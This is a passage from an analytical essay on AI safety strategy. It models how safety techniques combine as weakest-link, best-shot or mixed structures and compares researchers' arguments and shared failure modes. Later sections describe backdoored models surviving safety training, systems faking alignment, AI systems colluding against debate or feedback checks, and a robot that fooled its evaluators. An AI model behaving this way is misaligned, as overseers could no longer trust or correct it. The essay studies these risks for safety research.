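If safety needs all three techniques, improving one helps only if the other two work. For the least promising technique, the chance that both others work is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so raising its own chance of working by 0.1 adds 0.072 to the overall chance of success. If any one technique is enough, improving one helps only if the other two fail. For the least promising technique, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Huseby and Dahl show that, in general, the least reliable component has the greatest importance when the system needs every component, and the most reliable has the greatest importance when any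 one is enough.

The gains in the right-hand column are small because the overall chance is already 99%. That figure depends heavily on the techniques failing independently, and common-cause failures would lower it.

The numbers 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40 behind the left-hand column are Birnbaum measures. They add up to 1.57, which is more than one because several techniques can be critical at the same time. For example, if safety needs all three techniques and all three work, losing any one would make safety fail. Pivotal probabilities add up to one because only one technique can complete safety.

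The same method applies when safety has to arrive by a deadline, such as the release of an AI system that would be too dangerous without it. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2030, and A has a 2/3 chance of meeting it and B a 1/3 chance. If both techniques are needed, the chance of success is 2/9. Saving a year on B doubles this to 4/9, because B would then also meet the deadline in the case where it would otherwise have arrived at the end of 2031. Saving a year on A adds nothing, because A would still be late in the one case where it now misses the deadline. If either technique is enough, saving a year on B raises the chance of success from 7/9 to 8/9, and saving a year on A again adds nothing.

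With this deadline, B is the better choice under both structures, even though A is better under a best-shot structure when every month counts equally. The result is this clear-cut only because each technique has just three possible dates. If the dates were spread more evenly, the value of a small speed-up would depend on the chance that the technique narrowly misses the deadline, multiplied by the chance that having it ready would make the difference.

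### Mixed structures

The same reasoning works for any combination of requirements and alternatives. If safety needs C and either A or B, it arrives on this date:

T = max(min(T_A, T_B), T_C)

If any two of the three techniques are enough, safety arrives when the second of them is ready. For more complicated structures, a planner can list every minimal set of techniques sufficient for safety. Each set is complete when its last technique arrives, and safety arrives when the first set is complete. T is still the date of one of the techniques, so the pivotal probabilities still add up to one.

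Suppose C is equally likely to arrive in the middle of 2030, 2032 or 2034, independently of A and B. The table gives the average gain, in months, from speeding up each technique by six months.

| What safety needs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Any two | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Any one | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| C, and either A or B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.9 |

When any two techniques are enough, speeding up B helps most, because B tends to arrive between the other two. In the bottom row, where A and B are alternatives, C accounts for 4.9 of the six months, more than when safety needs all three. Either A or B can make up for a delay in the other, so C is more often the technique that holds up safety. Speeding up the bottleneck can therefore matter more in a partly weakest-link structure than in a pure one.

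A technique's place in the structure can matter more than how promising it is. Suppose again that safety requires C and either A or B, and that A, B and C have chances of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 of ever working. Adding 0.1 to the chance of C raises the overall chance by 0.09, compared with 0.045 for B and 0.018 for A. Improving C helps most, even though C is already the most likely to work, because nothing can replace it.

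When any two of three techniques are enough, a technique decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other two works. Huseby and Dahl find that the most reliable component matters most if every component has at least a one-half chance of working, and the least reliable matters most if every component has at most a one-half chance. A planner who knows that any two techniques are enough, but not whether their chances are above or below one half, can't tell which to improve.

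Another of their examples resembles a choice that AI safety researchers face, between one technique that might solve the whole problem and a package of techniques that work only together. In the example, a system works if one component works or if three others all work. If each component has a 50% chance of working, the single component is critical with probability 7/8 and each of the others with probability 1/8. If the single component has only a 10% chance and the others have 90% each, those probabilities become 0.271 and 0.729. A technique that could solve the whole problem alone has an advantage, but the techniques in the package can still matter more if they are much more likely to work.

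### Choosing without knowing the structure

A planner who doesn't know whether safety needs both A and B or just one of them can average over the two cases. Let w be the probability that it needs both, and 1 − w the probability that either is enough. Saving six months on B is worth an average of 4w + 2(1 − w) months, or 2 + 2w. Saving six months on A is worth 4 − 2w. B is the better choice if w is more than one half, and A if it is less.

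When w is one half, each choice is worth three months. If the planner knew the structure before choosing, the gain would be four months under either structure. Research that identified the structure would therefore be worth up to a month of earlier safety, even if it improved neither technique.

The stakes are higher for a large programme, such as one with two years of speed-up to divide. With w at one half, every division gains 12 months on average, because the gains under the two structures always add up to 24. A planner who doesn't know the structure therefore can't raise the average by moving money around, but could raise it by learning more about the structure. A planner who knew it would gain 14 months in one case and 18.7 in the other, an average of 16.3.

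With three techniques, speeding up one may be worth more on average than speeding up either of the others, even when the planner has no idea which structure is right. If each row of the table in the previous subsection has a 25% probability, saving six months on C is worth 2.7 months, compared with 1.7 for A and 1.6 for B. Speeding up C is worth the most because C is the most likely to be last and because it has no substitute in the bottom row.

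A month saved on one technique may also cost far more than a month saved on another. Suppose safety needs both A and B, and B is twice as likely to be finished last. The same grant could save either six months on A or two months on B. It is worth 6 × 1/3 = 2 months if it goes to A, and 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.3 months if it goes to B, so funding A is better. This may be common, because a technique is often last for the same reasons that make it hard to speed up.

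### When techniques share researchers or help one another

The calculations so far assume that each technique has its own staff, but researchers who finish one technique can often move to another. Suppose technique A takes two team-years and technique B takes six, safety requires both, and one team works on each. If the teams can't switch, A is ready after two years and B after six. Saving a team-year on B then brings safety forward by a year, but saving one on A makes no difference to the date.

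Now suppose A's team joins B's when it finishes and is just as productive there. Together they complete the eight team-years of work in four years, and saving a team-year on either technique brings safety forward by six months. Safety still needs both techniques, but the work on them follows the summation rule. If A's team is only half as productive on B, saving a team-year brings safety forward by four months on A and eight months on B.

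The weakest-link argument for ignoring A is therefore strongest when skills are specialised. A mathematician who works on formal verification may be of little use to a team that builds monitors. Money and computing power are easier to move, so saving them on A can help B even when the people can't switch. Van Slyke points out that activities using the same scarce resource may have to wait for one another. In the extreme case where a single team does all the work, a month saved on any required technique brings safety forward by a month.

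One technique may also help researchers build another. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, writes Birnbaum's measure as a partial derivative, which means that it holds the other components constant. If A is an interpretability tool that helps researchers find the flaws in B, bringing A forward brings B forward too. Suppose each month saved on A also saves k months on B. If safety needs both, the value of a month saved on A is then:

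P(A is last) + k × P(B is last)

If k is one quarter, saving six months on A also brings B forward by six weeks, and the average gain rises from two months to three. If k is more than one half, A becomes the better technique to speed up, although it is less likely to be last. If researchers can't start on B until A is finished, A can never be last, yet every month saved on it brings safety forward by a month. A scheduling network accounts for this automatically, because A then lies on every path and has a criticality index of one.

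When safety needs every technique, the best reason to work on an early one is that it can speed up a later one. But the help has to be real, so a funder who justifies a grant to A this way should be able to explain how A would speed up B, and by roughly how much.

### Running several approaches in parallel

Under a best-shot structure, a funder who can buy a large speed-up should concentrate it on one technique, but work on the others can still help. If A is the only project, safety arrives at the end of 2030 on average. If B continues alongside it and either is enough, the average date is June 2030, because B sometimes finishes first.

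Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied this choice for the research organisation RAND, with the US Air Force's development projects in mind. He thought the case for running competing projects was clearest when the technical advance was large, the best approach was very uncertain, and prototypes were cheap compared with the complete system. Nelson (1961), in *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts*, presented the argument to economists.

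Parallel work is most useful when its early stages reveal a lot about which approach will succeed, because the funder can then drop the others before they become expensive. In the example, a funder who has to commit two years of speed-up immediately should put them all on A, for an average gain of 18.7 months. A funder who could wait until it was clear which technique would arrive first would gain the full 24 months. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than the 5.3-month difference. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* names two benefits of parallel work besides better information: it keeps options open and protects against an approach that turns out badly.

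*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) covers uncertainty about whether an approach will succeed economically as well as technically. In AI safety, the equivalent of economic failure is a technique whose safety tax developers refuse to accept. A rival with a lower tax would then be valuable even if it arrived later.

Parallel research can also help when safety needs every technique. If B is the bottleneck and there are two ways to build it, B₁ and B₂, safety arrives at time max(T_A, min(T_B₁, T_B₂)). The structure is weakest-link across A and B, but best-shot between the two ways of building B. The funder should concentrate on B and may do well to pay for both ways while it is unclear which is faster.

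### Uranium enrichment in the Manhattan Project

Rival approaches can turn out to be parts of one solution, as happened in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. One of its two routes to a bomb required uranium with a high concentration of uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. By late 1942, several ways of separating this isotope were competing for support.

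According to the US Department of Energy's history (2010), the Manhattan Project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge method in November 1942 and sent gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation straight to full-scale production without pilot plants. A review committee then put gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant, because it doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, disagreed because the diffusion plant couldn't supply any enriched uranium until all of it was running, whereas the electromagnetic plant might produce enough for a bomb in 1944. The two sides compromised. Their dispute was largely about which method would produce enough uranium first, which is the natural question when either method might be enough by itself.

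In July 1943, Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as previously estimated. Meanwhile, engineers could not make a suitable barrier for K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, planners had originally expected K-25 to provide most of the uranium-235. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they decided late that summer that K-25 would enrich uranium only to about 50% and that Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, would finish the job. They also decided to double Y-12's capacity. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, now wanted to combine the methods to get enough material as soon as possible.

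Because both plants remained in doubt well into 1944, the Army added S-50 as a supplement and a backup, using a third method, liquid thermal diffusion. In the winter of 1944–45, according to Atomic Archive, Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols coordinated a schedule that ran all three processes in tandem. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, once every plant was running, S-50 raised the concentration of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, K-25 raised it to as much as 23% as more of the plant came into use, and Y-12 took it up to 90%.

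The final arrangement of the three uranium plants looks more like a mixed structure than a weakest-link one, because Y-12 was essential and the other plants increased how much it could produce. The Department of Energy concludes that it took all three to produce enough uranium for the war's only uranium bomb. But Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* cites an estimate that S-50 sped up production of that uranium by only a week. If so, the project could have managed without S-50 with only a short delay.

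While K-25 and Y-12 were alternatives, progress on the barrier mattered only if K-25 could overtake Y-12. Once K-25 supplied Y-12, even partial enrichment sped up production of the bomb's uranium. A stricter safety standard can have the same effect on safety techniques, because two methods that would each have met a modest standard may both be needed to meet the stricter one.

Groves could combine the methods only because the project had kept building K-25 while its success was in doubt. The project's leaders had cancelled the centrifuge when they still saw the methods as alternatives, so it was not available to add to the sequence.

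## Researchers' arguments about the structure of the alignment problem

Researchers who disagree about the structure of the alignment problem argue from what a solution would have to do, or from how a catastrophe would come about. Nobody has figures for alignment comparable to those of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed and how much each plant would enrich.

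### Four conditions for every proposal

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on four conditions that he thought any of them had to meet under the current approach to machine learning:

- Outer alignment: people would like the result if a model really pursued the objective it was trained on.
- Inner alignment: training produces a model that really does pursue that objective.
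- Training competitiveness: a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals can afford the training method without losing the lead.
- Performance competitiveness: the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI to do.

Doing nothing fails this test, although it can't cause a catastrophe, because it leaves the world no safer than it would have been anyway.

Hubinger's first proposal is to train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, then use transparency tools, a kind of interpretability method, to look for dangerous behaviour. Outer alignment is doubtful because an agent might learn to follow instructions only to gain resources. On inner alignment, Hubinger thought the tools could plausibly catch a model that had learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that was trying to trick them. Training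 might be expensive, especially if the features that make the environment safe also make it harder to simulate. In that case, progress on one condition would set back another.

Several of the proposals use imitative amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the two of them together, and the process repeats. Outer alignment depends on the people involved, and performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. In one version, a person with an earlier copy of the model checks the new one for deception. This version needs transparency tools that can expose deception, and it isn't competitive if models are too opaque to pass the check.

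The list of proposals reflects what looked promising in 2020, but later work still uses the conditions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies both competitiveness conditions to AI systems that only make predictions, and renames the first "implementation competitiveness".

Hubinger's conditions are weakest-link because a proposal must meet all of them, while his eleven proposals are best-shot because only one has to succeed. But the proposals overlap. Five use relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model to lower an overseer's estimate of how likely it is to behave catastrophically. Three others have transparency tools in their names.

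An invented example shows how much the overlap could matter. Suppose each proposal has a 50% chance of meeting each condition, independently of everything else. A single proposal then has a 6% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the eleven succeeds is 51%. Raising the chance of inner alignment from 50% to 60% for one proposal adds 0.7 percentage points to that overall chance. Now suppose all eleven depend on the same solution to inner alignment. The overall chance falls to 38%, and raising the chance that the shared solution works from 50% to 60% adds 7.7 points.

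### A hard core that most plans leave alone

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that plans for alignment do share a requirement of this kind, and that hardly anyone is working on it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares expects AI systems to reach a point where their abilities rapidly extend to many new domains but their alignment doesn't, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people clever enough to invent birth control.

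Soares reviews other researchers' plans and asks how each would handle the sharp left turn. One plan is to train systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. He says nobody knows how to make truthfulness survive the turn any better than other trained goals would. A second plan trains a separate system to report what the main one knows. Soares expects the main system's concepts to change too fast for the reporter to follow, and if the reporter does keep up, people must worry about its alignment too. A third plan splits AI into narrow services. Soares thinks the services will either be too weak to matter or contain a system that is dangerous by itself.

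He is less critical of two lines of work. One is the search for a common mathematical form behind the concepts that different minds use, which he thinks is at least aimed at the right problem. The other is interpretability, which he endorses. But he thinks it would solve the core problem only if the tools still worked after the turn, the system's design made it easy to direct, and the tools gave people enough understanding to direct it.

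Soares considers a solution to the core of the alignment problem "necessary but not sufficient", which makes the structure weakest-link. If the core is also the hardest part, the probability that it is pivotal is close to one.

The argument depends heavily on the sharp left turn. If a system gains most of its abilities through training, each step that makes it more capable is also a chance to shape its goals. Soares responds to this objection by predicting that many gains will come from outside training, just as much of what people can do comes from culture rather than genes. The evolutionary analogy gives this prediction limited support. Evolution shaped the brain's capacity to learn and its sense of reward, but it didn't train anyone's goals directly. Training an AI system may be more like raising a child, which does pass on many values.

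Another difficulty is that Soares tests each plan against the core even when its supporters meant it to do a different job. Supporters of the reporting system, for instance, meant it to supply one ingredient of outer alignment, while the sharp left turn is closer to a problem of inner alignment. If safety has a weakest-link structure, it may need both outer and inner alignment. Soares partly accepts this, since he endorses work on other real problems. He also warns that he has probably misunderstood some of the plans.

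Researchers can also doubt that they know where the core of the alignment problem is. They might do better to work on the most concrete obstacle they can find and see whether different approaches keep failing at the same place. Repeated failure there would be good evidence for a shared core, but until that happens, the core is a hypothesis about where future work will get stuck.

Even a sceptic has some reason to support work on the core. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the core exists and would be the last thing to arrive. In the other 80% of cases, work on the core is useless, and each of four ordinary techniques is equally likely to be pivotal. Speeding up the core by six months then saves an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 months overall, and speeding up one of the four techniques by six months saves the same amount (6 × 0.8 × ¼ = 1.2). But speeding up the core by a month may require many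 more resources.

Some researchers treat alignment mainly as a quantity of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* asks where it falls on a scale of difficulty that includes the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, and argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding. This view is closer to summation than to a weakest-link or best-shot structure, and it makes most sense if researchers can move to whatever work remains.

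### Interventions that might work alone

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky rejects the idea that the world needs a plan in which several things all have to go right. He thinks there is a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. He therefore prefers a "playbook", a set of interventions that can each improve the odds while others are neglected. A little success with one helps a little, which resembles summation. He also says a big enough success in one area could put the world in a very good position even if the others go poorly, which resembles best-shot.

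Karnofsky's four areas are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. The big success in alignment research would be a technique that works on systems far beyond human ability and is cheap enough for any company to adopt. For standards and monitoring, it would be a regime that the United States or other governments enforce internationally. For a careful company, it would be a lead of several months, which the company could use for automated alignment research. Karnofsky says the idea of a big success hardly applies to information security, unless someone builds an environment secure enough to hold misaligned systems more capable than people.

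These cases partly depend on one another. The alignment technique has to be both effective and cheap, so it must meet much the same conditions as Hubinger's proposals. The company's lead is useful mainly because it gives alignment researchers, human or artificial, more time. International standards also work partly by slowing everyone down and increasing investment in alignment, though Karnofsky adds that if the investment fails, companies might settle for more limited AI. He also thinks the world has to solve two problems, making the first powerful systems safe and then stopping anyone from deploying dangerous ones. He thinks the first problem might be easy, but if it is hard, solving only the second may do no more than gain time.

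Karnofsky's case for a playbook is strongest if the default odds are fairly good. Someone who thinks failure is almost certain without several separate successes will want a plan instead, and Karnofsky acknowledges that many of his critics disagree with him on this point. He finds the careful company the trickiest intervention, and he discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

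### Stopping a disaster at any of its steps

A more pessimistic argument leads to a similar recommendation. *Every point of intervention*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that advanced AI will kill everyone by default. But it points out that if the disaster needs several events to happen, preventing any one of them is enough to stop it, so each required event is a chance to intervene.

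The post describes five events that each have a probability of 0.9 and together cause a disaster. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which looks much less alarming than 0.9. The post warns against taking comfort from the lower figure, because multiplying is valid only if each 0.9 is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. If 0.9 is the probability of each event considered separately, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how the events are correlated. At 0.9, either all five happen or none does.

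Assume for now that the events are independent. The table shows what different interventions achieve.

| Intervention | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Lower one event from 0.9 to 0.8 | 52% |
| Lower all five from 0.9 to 0.8 | 33% |
| Lower one event from 0.9 to 0.4 | 26% |

*Every point of intervention* recommends a diverse portfolio, but the last two rows of the table seem to favour concentrating. The five probabilities fall by a total of 0.5 in both rows, and concentrating the reduction on one event works better, as is usual for a best-shot structure.

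The recommendation still holds because an event may have several possible causes. Different funders might pay for the same research, or different technologies might supply the same missing part. Suppose each event happens if either of two independent causes operates, one with a probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.8, so that the event has a probability of 0.9. If the first cause is easy to block and the second is nearly impossible to block, blocking the first lowers the event's probability to 0.8, but it can hardly be lowered any further. The result in the fourth row of the table is then unattainable, and the best available result comes from blocking the easy cause of each of the five events. Each event is still 80% likely, but the chance of disaster falls from 59% to 33%.

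Preventing any one event stops the disaster, but preventing an event for certain requires blocking all its causes. Hubinger's proposals have the same structure, since any one proposal is enough but works only if all its conditions are met.

The case for spreading effort across interventions is weaker when their failures are correlated, because whatever defeats one may defeat the rest. If campaigners can't persuade governments to ban research on advanced AI, they are probably also less likely to persuade the researchers to stop. The post suggests finding and addressing the cause the failures share. If one funder supports two research groups, for instance, persuading the funder may be better than approaching each group. The post says its outlook doesn't help much with setting priorities, and many of its interventions aim to stop advanced AI rather than make it safe. Its reasoning applies to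 safety techniques only where each could break the chain of events by itself.

### Threats, remedies and conditions

Researchers disagree partly because they treat different things as the components of the problem. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) lists direct physical harm from misuse, the effects of misinformation, upheaval from overly rapid change, and harm that AI systems cause autonomously. Someone who treats these threats as the components will see a weakest-link structure, because each needs its own safeguard. Someone comparing remedies for a single threat may see a best-shot structure instead.

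*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the simplest mixed case, a disaster that happens if A and B are both true or if C is true. To prevent it, people have to stop C and either A or B.

For example, suppose a filter against misuse arrives in 2027, and a system for restricting access, which would do the same job, arrives in 2029. A monitor that can contain autonomous harm arrives in 2030, and a training method that prevents it arrives in 2033. Both threats are then under control in 2030. A funder who asks only which remedy for misuse will come first would support the filter, and one who thinks all four techniques are necessary would support the training method. But both threats come under control sooner only if the monitor arrives earlier or the training method arrives more than three years earlier.

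Even when remedies address the same threat, they are alternatives only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai examine this by checking seven techniques against seven failure modes.

### When partial safety does harm

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that an early technique could make things worse, rather than at worst making no difference. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse. Similarly, they suggest that safety measures could postpone the first serious AI failure until systems are powerful enough to do much more damage.

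The argument has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly occur. The second is that the more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures raise that expected level of power. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't obviously become more dangerous over time.

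The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose the first failure would cause 1 unit of harm without safety measures and 10 with them. If failure is certain either way, the measures increase expected harm. If they lower the chance of ever having a failure to less than 10%, they reduce it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so much, because every measure depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. They also argue that even if AI strengthens both safety and the capacity for harm, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a failure is certain.

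A second reply is to limit the harm if prevention fails. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention and may encourage people to build more powerful systems. They concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate harm. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab, so climbing higher with handles could be a good idea.

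The remaining replies object to judging safety by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but answer that nobody can be sure later AI disasters are inevitable. Another reply is that people might learn from a failure. The paper answers that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because what people learn from one climb could change the next.

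*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a more modest version of the danger, the "dangerous valley", which doesn't assume that failure is certain. A developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer would suffer too. If alignment work lowers the risk somewhat, releasing the system may become worthwhile for the developer while the risk is still unacceptable to everyone else.

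Suppose that releasing a system earns the developer 10 and benefits society by 20, and that a catastrophe costs the developer 50 and society 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5 | −280 | no |
| 10% | 5 | −80 | yes |
| 1% | 9.5 | 10 | yes |

If one technique lowers the risk from 30% to 10% and a second lowers it to 1%, the first does harm until the second arrives. Speeding up only the first lengthens this dangerous period. The two techniques are beneficial together, so the harm comes from the time between their arrivals.

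Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let regulators block a release like the one in the middle row, and they are confident that such measures can make alignment work very beneficial overall. If the licences are effective, speeding up the first technique alone neither helps nor harms, as in an ordinary weakest-link structure. The valley is therefore a reason to pay attention to the order in which techniques arrive and to the rules for releasing systems, but only a weak reason to stop safety research.

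### Discovering a technique and acting on research

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argues that science is a "strong-link problem", his term for best-shot. In his view, science advances through its best discoveries, and bad theories eventually disappear without doing much damage. Food safety, by contrast, depends on the worst food, so inspectors are useful. He therefore thinks peer review and cautious grant panels do more harm by blocking unusual ideas than good by stopping poor work. For AI safety, this would favour funding many strange proposals and tolerating a high rate of failure.

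His critics answer that people act on research long before other researchers correct it. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism did great harm, although better studies contradicted it. On this view, discovering what is true may be a best-shot problem, but ensuring that doctors, officials and the public rely on sound results is closer to a weakest-link problem.

AI developers rely on research results when they decide to release a system, and those results can be misleading. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. A similar mistake in testing a powerful system could lead a developer to release it, even if another laboratory had already found a technique that worked.

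## Failure modes that alignment techniques share

If any one technique is enough for safety, harm occurs only if all of them fail. Having several should therefore make safety much more likely, though how much depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai prefer defence in depth to searching for one extremely dependable technique, but they also ask whether the combined techniques would all fail under the same conditions.

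Some researchers doubt that any single technique could be dependable enough, partly because, as Cappelen and colleagues argue, every technique relies on fallible people and devices. Even a mathematical proof of safety may define safety too narrowly, or cover a system that performs too poorly for anyone to use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that such guarantees depend on the right specification and model of the world. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety.

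Defence in depth is often compared to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses this comparison to argue that several flawed techniques can protect much better than one, but extra techniques don't help if they all fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoor could survive a combination of RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training.

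### How much a shared cause matters

Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 0.1, the same as for any one of them alone, and the single better technique is ten times less likely to fail.

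Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. Nuclear engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest occur independently. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, then:

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three safeguards each fail with probability p = 0.1, and a fraction β = 0.1 of those failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. If the safeguards failed independently, it would be 0.001.

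| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | If a tenth of failures are shared | If all failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

If each safeguard fails with probability 0.1 and a tenth of those failures have a cause common to all safeguards, that shared cause has a probability of 0.01. Adding safeguards can't bring the chance of joint failure below this, so ten of them are no safer than Dung and Mai's single technique with a failure probability of 0.01. Adding a fourth safeguard to three lowers the chance of joint failure only from 0.011 to 0.010, but halving the share of common failures lowers it to 0.006.

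Dung and Mai therefore think funders should often choose a technique that fails under different conditions over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Suppose the existing technique fails 10% of the time. One possible second technique fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails. Another fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one. The chance that both techniques fail is 5% with the more reliable addition and 2% with the less reliable one.

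Even a very low chance of failure per use may be too high. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that rare failures add up over millions of uses. If the safeguards all fail together once in a million uses on average, and each use is independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Nobody can yet observe how techniques would fail in AI systems far more capable than today's, so Dung and Mai work from how each technique operates. They consider RLHF, RLAIF, debate and Scientist AI, along with three others:

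- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable system, in the hope that the system will perform better than its supervisor. Experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not all.
- Representation engineering is an interpretability method that changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal patterns.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. Training then produces a stronger system that can do the whole task, and the process repeats.

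Some failure modes are specific to one technique. Debate, for instance, may fail if people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven general conditions that could defeat many techniques:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities advance in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: systems develop a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned early in training.
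- Collusion: AI systems work together to defeat techniques that use one system to train or check another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in many other areas, as has happened with models trained to write insecure code.
- Hard evaluation: judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a system behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

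In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the condition a failure mode of the technique.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
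| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF avoids collusion because people give all the feedback, and in standard practice no small group has much influence over the feedback. In RLAIF, the system that gives feedback might collude with the one in training. Two debaters might also collude against the human judge. Debate can help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but Dung and Mai doubt that it works at every level of capability. By analogy, they argue, gorillas couldn't reliably judge a debate between humans.

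Iterated amplification also depends on human ability, because a task may eventually be too complex for a person to break down. Dung and Mai count this as a safety tax rather than a capability failure. The system doesn't learn to do a task that a person can't break down, which only makes it less useful. In debate, however, training may continue on bad judgments if the human judge can't follow the debate.

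### Some technique for every condition

Each of the seven techniques fails under at least one condition, so none looks sufficient alone. But for each condition, at least one technique withstands it. If only one of these conditions arises, a single technique that withstands it may be enough, which is a best-shot structure. Developers don't know which condition they will face, however, so they need a technique for every condition that might arise, which is a weakest-link structure.

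Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering are a promising pair. Debate could expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss. Representation engineering withstands high capability, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, all of which are failure modes of debate. It also has a low safety tax, while debate's is uncertain. But dangerous generalisation is a failure mode of both. Debate depends on honesty learned in training carrying over to other situations, and representation engineering might teach a system to deceive more skilfully instead of making it honest.

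In the table, only Scientist AI withstands dangerous generalisation, because it is meant to remove goal-directed behaviour altogether rather than train a system to have good goals. If we ignore the safety tax, its only other gaps are capability and collusion, where its entries are unclear. Representation engineering and iterated amplification each cover both. The table therefore implies a mixed structure, in which safety needs Scientist AI and either representation engineering or iterated amplification. Representation engineering already exists and takes fairly few resources to add to ordinary models, so if it works as well as the table suggests, Scientist AI is the bottleneck.

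That conclusion assumes that only one condition arises at a time. A system that pretends to be aligned might also collude with other systems. Debate then fails because of the collusion and representation engineering fails because of the deception, even though each technique can withstand the condition that defeats the other. Dung and Mai suggest using debate during training to prevent deception from developing, then adding representation engineering as another layer. But if collusion defeats debate, deception can still develop and defeat representation engineering too.

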